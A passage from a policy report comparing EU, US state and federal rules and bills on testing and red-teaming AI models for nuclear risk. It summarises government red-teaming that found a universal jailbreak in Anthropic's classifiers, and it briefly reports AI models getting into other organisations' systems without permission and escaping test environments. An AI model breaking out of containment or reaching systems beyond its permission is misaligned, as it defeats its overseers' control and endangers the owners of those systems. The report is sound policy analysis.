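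Two other arguments might help the Commission. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the hacked company was real. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly. The better argument is based on internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that a model can count as being on the market once its developer puts it into service in its own system. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that relied on an unreleased model for its daily work might therefore already have duties. If a model in one of the incidents was already on sale, the case for the research exemption would be weaker still.

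The outcome matters for nuclear testing because some useful tests are dangerous to run. A team that has a model attack a copy of a power plant's control system needs to be sure the model cannot reach a real one. If the companies are right, the Commission could require the test's results when the model is released but could do little about how the team contained the model during the test.

### Three state laws compared

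California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three. All three could lose force if Congress overrides state laws on AI development.

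| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same computing and revenue figures | Same computing figure, with a revenue test for large developers |
| Is a particular test required? | No; developers disclose their risk assessments | No; much the same | No; much the same, with an audit added |
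| Nuclear harm | Help with a nuclear weapon, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Similar | Similar |
| Outsiders | Developer discloses whether it used them | Developer discloses whether it used them | Independent audit compulsory for large developers |

Despite the "no" in the second row, large developers will in practice have to test something. They must write and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new model that includes its risk assessment. But each company chooses its own testing method, and a benchmark might be enough. In California, a large developer must also follow its published framework, so a promise to red-team for nuclear risk becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This rule is useful, but it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

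State penalties are much smaller than the EU's. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first.

According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce industry opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then dropped it. Illinois kept one, but its value depends on what the third parties do. CSIS discusses it as a form of third-party model evaluation, while the Future of Privacy Forum calls it an audit, which need not involve attacking the model.

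### How nuclear harm enters the California definition

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

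SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with making a weapon better than it covers the other three routes to nuclear danger. Help with obtaining nuclear material probably counts as assistance in creating a weapon, though a company could argue that forging an export form isn't expert-level assistance. A cyberattack on a nuclear plant counts if the model acts largely alone, but apparently not if a human hacker directs it at every step, because the model then has meaningful human oversight. Advice to a president in a crisis is mostly outside the definition, because SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

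SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is reasonable for a fact in a textbook, but much less clearly so for a model that selects and combines a hundred published facts. A developer could argue that each fact is public, and California's attorney general could reply that the combination is not. The Energy Department, similarly, still withholds the Nth Country physicists' reading list. The attorney general would have the better argument, but the wording allows both.

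### One release under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU's Code and wants to release the model in Europe and California on June 1.

In the EU, the developer first notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold. If it does so on April 1, it must finalise its safety framework by April 29, four weeks later. The Code also requires this at least two weeks before release, but here April 29 comes first. The developer writes its nuclear scenarios, tests the model at full ability and brings in independent evaluators.

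Suppose the evaluators find that the model without safeguards gives amateurs real help planning to acquire nuclear material, but that the safeguards block nearly every attempt. The company must place the model in one of its tiers, allow for the chance that somebody will defeat the safeguards, and release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office should have the Model Report, with the evaluators' findings and the random samples, by June 1. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends its main reasons for release without delay.

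In California, the company must already have published its framework. On or before June 1 it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, what it did about them and how far outsiders took part. The company can use the same tests for both documents. It does not have to give the samples to any California official, and SB 53 contains no general standard of acceptable risk that could hold up the release. The company would break the law if it misdescribed the finding, or if it released the model after promising in its own framework to withhold such a model.

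### Colorado's incentive to red-team

Colorado's 2024 AI law concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It gave a company a legal defence if the company found a violation through user feedback, internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming" (as NIST defines or uses those terms) and then fixed it. The company also had to follow NIST's risk-management framework or a comparable one.

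Such a defence gives a company a reason to look for problems, even if it worries that bad results could be used against it in court. Tying the defence to NIST's usage of "red team" was less helpful, because NIST's glossary describes a red team as imitating an attacker, while its generative AI profile uses the term more loosely. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, while they argued over rewriting it, so a company should check the current text before relying on the defence.

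### Guidance in China and Japan

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of their training material. A revised version in 2025 added a warning about losing control of knowledge related to them. The framework is voluntary, and a developer could follow its advice on training data without red-teaming the model for nuclear risk.

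The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, which Japan's AI Safety Institute first published in 2024, defines red-teaming as checking how well an organisation's safety measures work from the viewpoint of someone attacking its AI system. The attacker's viewpoint is essential, as it is in computer security, so running two hundred prepared questions with no attacker in mind would not qualify. Following the guide is voluntary.

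## Federal testing by agreement in the United States, 2024 to 2026

No federal law in the United States requires developers to hand over AI models for testing, so federal testing depends on their agreement. By May 2026, five large developers had agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examine their models, often before release. In June, President Trump ordered officials to design another voluntary arrangement, led by intelligence, cybersecurity and Treasury officials. In September, six companies promised Trump they would bring in outside auditors. CAISI's agreements allow nuclear specialists to take part in testing. The June order does not mention nuclear weapons, and the companies' September promises do not seem to either.

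### What the companies agreed with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In February 2026, Trump had told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which raised the question of whether they could still test it. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI, at least, was "ongoing", according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

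CAISI evaluates the companies' models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, from China.

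NIST did not announce how long CAISI has to test each model or what result would count as alarming. It describes any improvements that companies make after testing as voluntary, so a developer could release a model even if CAISI found that it gave real help with a weapon. Most companies would hesitate to do so, because the administration has already cut off one AI supplier and has other ways to punish a company. But this pressure depends on who is in office and what they care about.

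The testing also depends on who runs CAISI. Axios reported that the current director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### How nuclear specialists can take part

CAISI gets outside expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories among the founding members, along with defence, homeland security and health agencies. NIST put "radiological and nuclear security" first among the subjects the group would cover. The members were to jointly develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-team exercises. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

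If a developer gives CAISI a version of its new model without safeguards, CAISI's staff and a weapons specialist from one of the laboratories can test it together in a classified facility, as the agreements allow. Neither could run the test well alone. CAISI's staff know how to get the most out of a model, for instance by connecting it to tools, while the specialist knows which questions matter and whether the answers are right.

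Whether they have done this for nuclear risk is not public. NIST gave no breakdown of the 40 evaluations by subject. It wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate" and regularly give feedback through the task force. That could mean a laboratory physicist spends a month attacking a model or only comments on someone else's results at a meeting.

It is also less clear now which agency would lead a test of an AI system for nuclear risk. NIST presented the task force as a way to carry out Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, which put the Energy Department in charge of those tests. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but agencies don't need a presidential directive to cooperate, so the task force may well be continuing as before.

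### What government testers found at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company learned from this kind of testing. Over about a year, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. They tested the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

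The testers found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. The most consequential was a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic decided that this jailbreak exposed a class of weaknesses and redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

Anthropic credits much of this to the access it gave the testers. They had models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also had design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the exact rules on what the model must refuse, which helped them focus their search. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt. In the library example, the five testers would be told after every question how suspicious the chatbot's filter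 had rated it.

The length of the work also mattered. Anthropic found single evaluations useful, but uncovering the more complicated weaknesses required testers who knew the system well. The two sides were in contact every day during critical phases. Contestants at DEF CON, by comparison, had 50 minutes each.

These lessons are sensible, but they come from the company whose product was tested, and it did not publish how many hours the testers spent or how many attacks failed. Testers who can see a classifier's scores, which criminals cannot, will also find more weaknesses, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

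Such close cooperation would be harder in nuclear testing, because testers could not show engineers without clearance an attack that used Restricted Data. The NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators only partly solved that problem.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In early May 2026, according to Axios, reports emerged that the administration was considering making developers clear new models with the government before release. The order that Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, stopped well short of that. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary process with four main steps:

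1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
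4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, share responsibility for the process. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It is separate from the NNSA, which looks after nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, even though its secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing.

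The 30 days are counted back from the date a company first gives a covered model to selected organizations, which may be earlier than its public release. If a company planned to give a model to a bank and an electricity supplier on September 1, and to everyone else on October 1, the government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest, 60 days before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer three and still be within the order's terms. Trump also did not specify what officials should do with the model during that time. They could run a month of tests, or use it to look for flaws in government software.

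Under the order, none of this may be read as "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to take part and still release its model without violating the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that the process will remain as optional as it looks. It argues that once most large developers take part, the others may face informal pressure to join, and participation could become the standard for judging whether a company was careful. The firm also notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, because the criteria are classified, and that the public cannot comment on them. Foreign developers may be reluctant to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

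These worries are reasonable, but the firm goes too far in calling the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. CAISI had announced its three new agreements four weeks earlier and had already tested unreleased models.

### Whether the order covers nuclear risk

The order does not mention nuclear weapons or the Energy Department. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI.

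The process could still cover nuclear risk indirectly. A model that is very good at hacking could be used against a nuclear plant, so the benchmarks measure part of that risk, though they may not test control systems like a plant's. A plant's operator might become a trusted partner and use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. The officials designing the process must also coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they could bring in the Energy Department.

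None of this tests what a model knows about weapons. A model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at combining published physics into correct statements about bomb design would fall below the threshold, however alarming those statements were. In practice, the most capable models tend to be good at many things, so the models that the NSA designates for their hacking ability are probably the ones that a nuclear specialist would want to examine. But the designation does not lead to any testing for nuclear risk, and a company could decline if the NNSA asked to test its model.

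### The case for publishing the framework

By September 9, more than a month after the deadline, the administration had not published the framework. That day, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for it, in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories were an unusual mix, including the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government.

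The signatories argued that a government with first access to powerful models gains the power to deny or restrict the public's access to them. They wrote that a framework known only to the largest developers would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could let the big companies shape the rules in their favour. They also argued that Congress could not sensibly write laws on testing without knowing how the existing process worked.

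The first of these arguments is legally the weakest, since the order disclaims any power to license or block a model. It is stronger if Ropes & Gray is right that companies can come to be expected to follow voluntary processes. A company may delay its release after a worried call from the NSA in week three, even if no one orders it to, and the public would have no way to find out why.

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If the benchmark questions became public, a developer could deliberately or accidentally train its model to score just under the threshold. A list of the abilities that most worry the NSA would also show foreign intelligence services roughly where American systems are weak. Companies will not hand over an unreleased model if their competitors can read about it. The signatories themselves accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some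 parts of the framework.

But these reasons for secrecy apply to the questions, the scores and the companies' secrets, not to how long a review normally takes, how a company can contest a decision or how officials choose trusted partners. The EU keeps developers' reports confidential but still publishes the procedure under which it can demand a model. Publishing the American procedure would also show whether officials have added nuclear risk to the process, which nobody can tell from the order alone.

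### What six companies promised in September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a shorter and looser document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's December statement lists Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. Mascellino's list does not include Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

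By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These incidents put the companies under some pressure to make a commitment, so the accord includes one that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

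On December 3 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed dates with them. It is separate from the TRAINS Taskforce, which works with CAISI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October it had told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

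The accord has four layers, and most of them concern how a company supervises itself:

| What the companies promised | Date agreed in December | Does it require anyone to test a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | In effect yes, but the company chooses how |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | December 31, 2026 | Not necessarily |
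| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Not necessarily |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | No |

The outside auditor is the most promising part and the hardest to assess. Under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator would judge whether the controls work. An evaluator might do that by attacking the model, while an auditor might only read the company's test records. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean either. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline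 for finishing. A company could therefore keep its December promise just by signing a contract with an auditor.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). He seems right, and the dates do little to change this, because each company will be judged against internal standards it writes itself. The dates do have some value, because by February 2027 it should be possible to ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor has been allowed to see.

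The accord offers very little on nuclear risk. According to Mascellino, the internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, among other risks. Nuclear weapons are missing from that list, as they were from the companies' promises to Biden in 2023. Even without staff who hold security clearances, a commercial auditor could usefully check whether the NNSA had tested the released version and whether the company had acted on what the agency told it.

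### A bill to put voluntary testing into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI's work a statutory basis, so that a later commerce secretary could not simply drop it. A version dated June 22, 2026 (House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, with which companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. The bill lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks to evaluate and requires the center's director to consult the secretary of energy. It therefore covers nuclear risk more clearly than anything Trump has signed in public.

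The bill would authorise $20 million a year and let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on pay. The centre would have no power to regulate, and the whole arrangement would expire after five years.

The confidentiality rules are the bill's most debatable part. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This gives developers good reason to be open with the testers. But if a company's own files showed its model helping amateurs to obtain nuclear material, California's officials probably could not use those files to regulate the company. Congress would be giving up some enforcement to get better information. That may be fair while testing is voluntary, but it would be hard to defend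 if the testers found something serious and the company ignored it.

### Warner's bill and the 21-day rule

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the model's weights and the software needed to run it. Trump's order leaves access voluntary and sets a maximum period for it. Under Warner's bill, only following the NSA's security advice would be voluntary.

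A developer that failed to provide access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and would then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. At the minimum rate, a month's delay would cost about $3 million, a small sum for a company whose model earns far more. The fine would apply for each day that the model was available without the NSA's guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance. A company that handed over its model late and put it back on sale might therefore keep paying fines while it waited for the guidance.

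Warner defines a frontier model by how well it can perform, or could perform after modification, tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, with no computing threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would work out how to measure those abilities. The board would have members from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, but none from the Energy Department. It would also include outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

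The NSA's guidance could cover nuclear risk, since it is supposed to address foreign actors' use of models to design or develop weapons. Other agencies could use the NSA's testing facility if they covered the cost, so the NNSA might run its own tests there. The board would have difficulty with nuclear questions. Warner would have its members cleared to Top Secret, with access managed under the executive order on ordinary classified information. Restricted Data falls under the Atomic Energy Act, so the board might need separate arrangements before it could see the evidence on weapon design. The ATOMIC Act would avoid that problem by giving the testing to national laboratories that already handle such information.

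## How the US bills of 2026 define red-teaming

In February and April 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would define red-teaming in federal law. Both definitions require an adversary, which President Biden's 2023 order left optional, so a routine check with no attacker in mind would not count as red-teaming. The Senate definition has nine words and the House definition has 56. Neither bill would require companies to red-team, so the wording matters mostly because lawmakers could reuse it in later laws.

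### The two wordings

Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which defines red-teaming only as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system".

A definition of blue-teaming, named after the defenders in a war game, appears beside this one. When an organisation needs an "independent technical review" of its security, a blue team evaluates the system's vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. If a red team got the library's chatbot to list a neighbour's loans, a blue team might find that the chatbot can read the entire loan database and recommend cutting off that access. Only the blue-teaming definition mentions independence, so a company's own staff could do the red-teaming.

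The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026), introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, defines red teaming as "structured testing in a controlled environment" that imitates the real world. Testers must use adversarial methods to look for flaws, vulnerabilities and risks, such as harmful outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse.

Lieu and Obernolte also exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, from the term "artificial intelligence system". A chatbot is presumably still covered, because the AI is the product. An AI assistant inside a word processor may not be covered, although an attacker could hide instructions for it in a document.

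### Where the wordings came from

The nine words date from April 2024, when Senator Maria Cantwell, Young and others introduced an earlier version of the Senate bill. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) prints that original text, struck out, above its replacement. The original definition followed the nine words with another 34 listing what testers should look for, and the replacement omits this list. The Commerce Committee voted to send the bill forward with the replacement text on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024).

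The committee may have had no particular objection to the list, since it also cut the proposed AI institute's functions from 20 to seven. One of those other changes probably matters more. The original allowed the institute to perform red-teaming itself, with partners, when its director thought it appropriate. The replacement limited its role to "supporting" red-teaming, and Young's 2026 bill keeps that word.

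Another U.S. Senate text, apparently a version of the TEST AI Act, uses the same nine words. Encode, an advocacy group, described that act as a way to carry out the 2023 order's plans for red-teaming and add blue-teaming.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) kept the list, and its 56-word definition is identical to the one in the 2026 bill. The science committee passed the 2024 bill in September 2024, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

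The House definition seems to combine two older texts. It says testers "find flaws and vulnerabilities", as in Biden's order, and "identify risks, flaws, and vulnerabilities", as in the wording the Senate committee deleted. This repetition remained in 2026. Both chambers also dropped "discriminatory" from the order's phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs", though discriminatory outputs can still be harmful.

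### What each element lets in and keeps out

| Element | Senate wording (S. 3952) | House wording (H.R. 8516) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Required ("structured") | Required ("structured") |
| Adversary | Required ("adversarial testing") | Required ("adversarial methods") |
| Controlled setting | Not mentioned | Required |
| Developer's cooperation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Realism | Not mentioned | Required |
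| Targets | Not mentioned | Flaws, vulnerabilities and risks, with examples |

"Adversarial" has at least two meanings. In computer security, it usually means that testers imitate an opponent with a goal. In machine learning, an input is adversarial if it is designed to make a model fail, even if no real opponent would send it. The House phrase "adversarial methods" easily covers the machine-learning sense, while the Senate phrase could mean either.

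The word could be read more narrowly. Warner's bill defines "adversarial-artificial intelligence" as techniques for studying or manipulating a system to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or a neighbouring one. This includes getting around a model's safety mechanisms, but apparently not asking a model what it knows after its developer has switched those mechanisms off.

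Both definitions of red-teaming suit tests of a model's safeguards better than tests of its capabilities, and testing AI for nuclear risk requires both kinds of test. If a physicist asks a model without safeguards plain questions about weapon design, the exchange is hardly adversarial, because there are no safeguards to get past. A correct answer would be a "harmful output" under the House wording, but it isn't a flaw in the usual sense. When an aide to the ATOMIC Act's sponsor called that bill's research "red teaming", Deseret News (2026) explained the term as including the search for "dangerous capabilities", which neither definition mentions.

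A controlled setting keeps testers from harming real users. But a strict reading of the requirement excludes attacks on a live service, where some weaknesses first show up because the filters, user accounts and monitoring have to work together.

The House wording also requires the controlled setting to simulate real-world conditions, but control and realism can conflict. The NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret cloud, where its staff could ask questions based on secrets that ordinary users don't have. This simulates an attacker who works for a nuclear-armed state reasonably well, but a curious student poorly. To apply the House wording, an official must first decide which attacker the test should imitate.

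Neither definition requires the developer's cooperation, which Biden's order had described as common. This is sensible because it lets CAISI red-team a downloadable model from China without asking anyone. But neither mentions authorisation, which distinguishes a red team from intruders in NIST's glossary. A criminal gang's well-planned attack would meet the nine-word definition and still be illegal, so outside researchers can't rely on the definition for permission.

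The list of targets excludes very little, since it only gives examples and one of them is the broad term "limitations". Its main use may be to make clear that red-teaming covers more than hacking.

### What "structured" could mean

Neither bill defines "structured". The word presumably rules out a person idly typing at a chatbot, but a one-page plan might be enough. In practice, a well-organised exercise could have five parts, shown here for the five people the library hired to attack its chatbot:

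- A threat model describes the attacker. The testers play a stranger who knows a neighbour's name but has no library card.
- A written scope sets out what they will test. They attack this month's version of the website chatbot, and leave the staff email system alone.
- Rules of engagement limit what they may do. They use invented members with invented loans, and they know whom to telephone if something goes wrong.
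- Stopping rules settle when to finish. The test lasts a week, but it stops at once if a real member's record appears.
- Records show what happened. The testers keep every prompt and reply, including the failures, so that somebody else can check the result or repeat the attack after a fix.

Stopping rules and records are harder to write for nuclear tests. If a tester without clearance gets an answer that looks like Restricted Data, the rules must cover who may read it, where it can be stored and whether the tester can continue. The record of a successful attack may be classified, so the engineers who must fix the problem might not be allowed to see it.

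The word "structured" probably doesn't imply all five parts. The same section of the Senate bill defines a "testbed" as a facility equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". Its definition of red-teaming doesn't call for rigour or replicability, so a company could reasonably argue that "structured" means something less.

### Six borderline cases

The verdicts below are readings of the text, since neither definition is law and no court or agency has interpreted them.

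| Kind of test | Senate wording | House wording |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with fixed questions | No, unless the questions are attacks | No; doubtful even if the questions are attacks |
| Automated attack run | Yes | Probably, if the test copy resembles the real product |
| Free exploration by experts | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ordinary quality testing | No | No |
| Study of people with and without the model | Doubtful | Arguable |
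| Public bug bounty | Probably | Not on a live service |

A benchmark of 200 questions about opening hours follows a plan but does not involve an adversary. A fixed set of known jailbreak prompts is harder to classify. These prompts are attacks, so the Senate wording probably covers them. Under the House wording, someone could object that a fixed list cannot change tactics after the first refusal, as a real attacker would.

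Neither wording requires a human tester. In an automated attack run, a program writes thousands of prompts, keeps the ones that work and varies them. The program has no motive and does not imitate any particular person, but its methods are clearly adversarial.

Free exploration may not count as red-teaming under the bills, even when experts do it. Suppose three retired weapons designers spend a month exploring a model out of curiosity and take no notes. They could easily find more than anyone else, but their work is hardly structured and may not be adversarial. The same work would probably qualify if their employer had given them a written scope and asked them to keep records.

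Ordinary quality testing does not count as red-teaming under either definition, even when it finds a serious problem. Suppose library staff check that a new version of the library's AI system still gives the right opening hours, and notice that it insults people with foreign names. The library needs to fix that harmful output, even though the staff found it through ordinary testing.

Whether a study comparing people with and without the model counts as red-teaming depends on what the participants do. In Gupta and colleagues' study, they played attackers and planned an attack, which is adversarial in a sense, but their target was an imagined public and they weren't trying to make the model fail. The House wording fits somewhat better because such a study is controlled, is meant to imitate real conditions and looks for "potential risks associated with the misuse" of a system. If participants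 also had to get past the model's safeguards, the case for calling the study red-teaming would be stronger under either wording.

A company that offers a bug bounty normally publishes rules on what outsiders may attack, and these rules give the testing some structure. The Senate wording therefore probably covers bounties, as Biden's order arguably did. The House wording excludes a bounty on a live service but could allow one on a separate test copy.

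### Whether a longer definition would prevent token exercises

The best argument for a short definition is that testing changes faster than statutes. At the public contest in 2023, people typed messages to chatbots. By 2026, testers were also running models that could act on their own, and some of those models had broken out of their test environments. The nine-word definition covers both kinds of testing, but a lawyer could question whether a test from which the model escaped took place in a "controlled" environment, as the House definition requires.

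Congress has also shown little sign of revising these texts carefully. Lieu and Obernolte's definition repeats the 2024 wording exactly, including the duplicated phrase, so a mistake in a long definition could last for years.

A short definition leaves someone else to work out the details. Under S. 3952, the centre at NIST would develop voluntary guidelines and contribute to voluntary technical standards for testing. The centre's listed functions do not require it to define adequate red-teaming, so the details might never be settled.

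Supporters of a long definition reasonably worry that a company could satisfy a nine-word one with a token exercise, but the 56-word House definition doesn't solve this problem. A company could give five interns a test copy of its chatbot for an afternoon, with a one-page plan in which they pose as thieves. That test appears to meet the whole definition, because it is structured, adversarial, controlled, passably realistic and aimed at misuse. The definition would not cover three months of attacks on the live service by a former weapons designer.

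The House definition adds conditions about the setting, but a token exercise is weak because of who the testers are, how much time they have and what access they get. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, addresses who the testers are. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, with tests that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques expected in the real world, and red teams with expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Anyone who violated the bill's requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

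The short definition seems better, as long as any law that requires red-teaming also sets a minimum level of effort. The long definition excludes some useful tests and adds little protection.

Legislators can also avoid the term. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act, never uses "red-teaming". Alongside its voluntary evaluations, it lists threats that the new centre must address, including jailbreaks, data leakage and theft of a model by repeated querying. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) the same month defines an AI security purpose broadly, to include testing for, investigating or reducing certain security risks by any method. Neither approach requires anyone to decide whether a bug bounty is red-teaming, but a tester could choose a weak method under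 both.

### What the definitions would be used for

The Senate bill lists supporting red-teaming as one of the centre's 17 functions. The centre would rely on public or voluntarily provided information and gain no new enforcement power. If officials decided that a bug bounty wasn't red-teaming, they could probably still study it under another function.

The same bill's red-teaming definition does not apply to its more important passage, on nuclear testing. NIST and the Energy Department would run a joint testing programme, using classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. It would prioritise finding security vulnerabilities, including those related to nuclear threats. The agencies would have to develop automated, repeatable tests as far as practicable and hold a hackathon, but the passage does not specifically require anyone to act as a nuclear adversary. Companies could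 choose whether to submit their models, and the programme would end after seven years.

Under the House bill, the proposed centre "may" carry out research using several methods, including red teaming. The centre could not regulate companies or make them share data. The authorised budget is $10 million for 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) criticised the 2024 versions of both bills for this indirect language, which the 2026 versions keep. The institute wanted the government centre to be able to red-team systems itself, because the centre could offer resources and expertise that companies are unlikely to have in-house. That argument is especially strong for nuclear risk, because government experts are more likely than company staff to hold the necessary security clearances.

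Laws and bills that impose duties tend to leave red-teaming undefined. Warner's bill would fine developers that withheld a model from the NSA, but its definitions do not include red-teaming. The EU requires "adversarial testing" without defining it.

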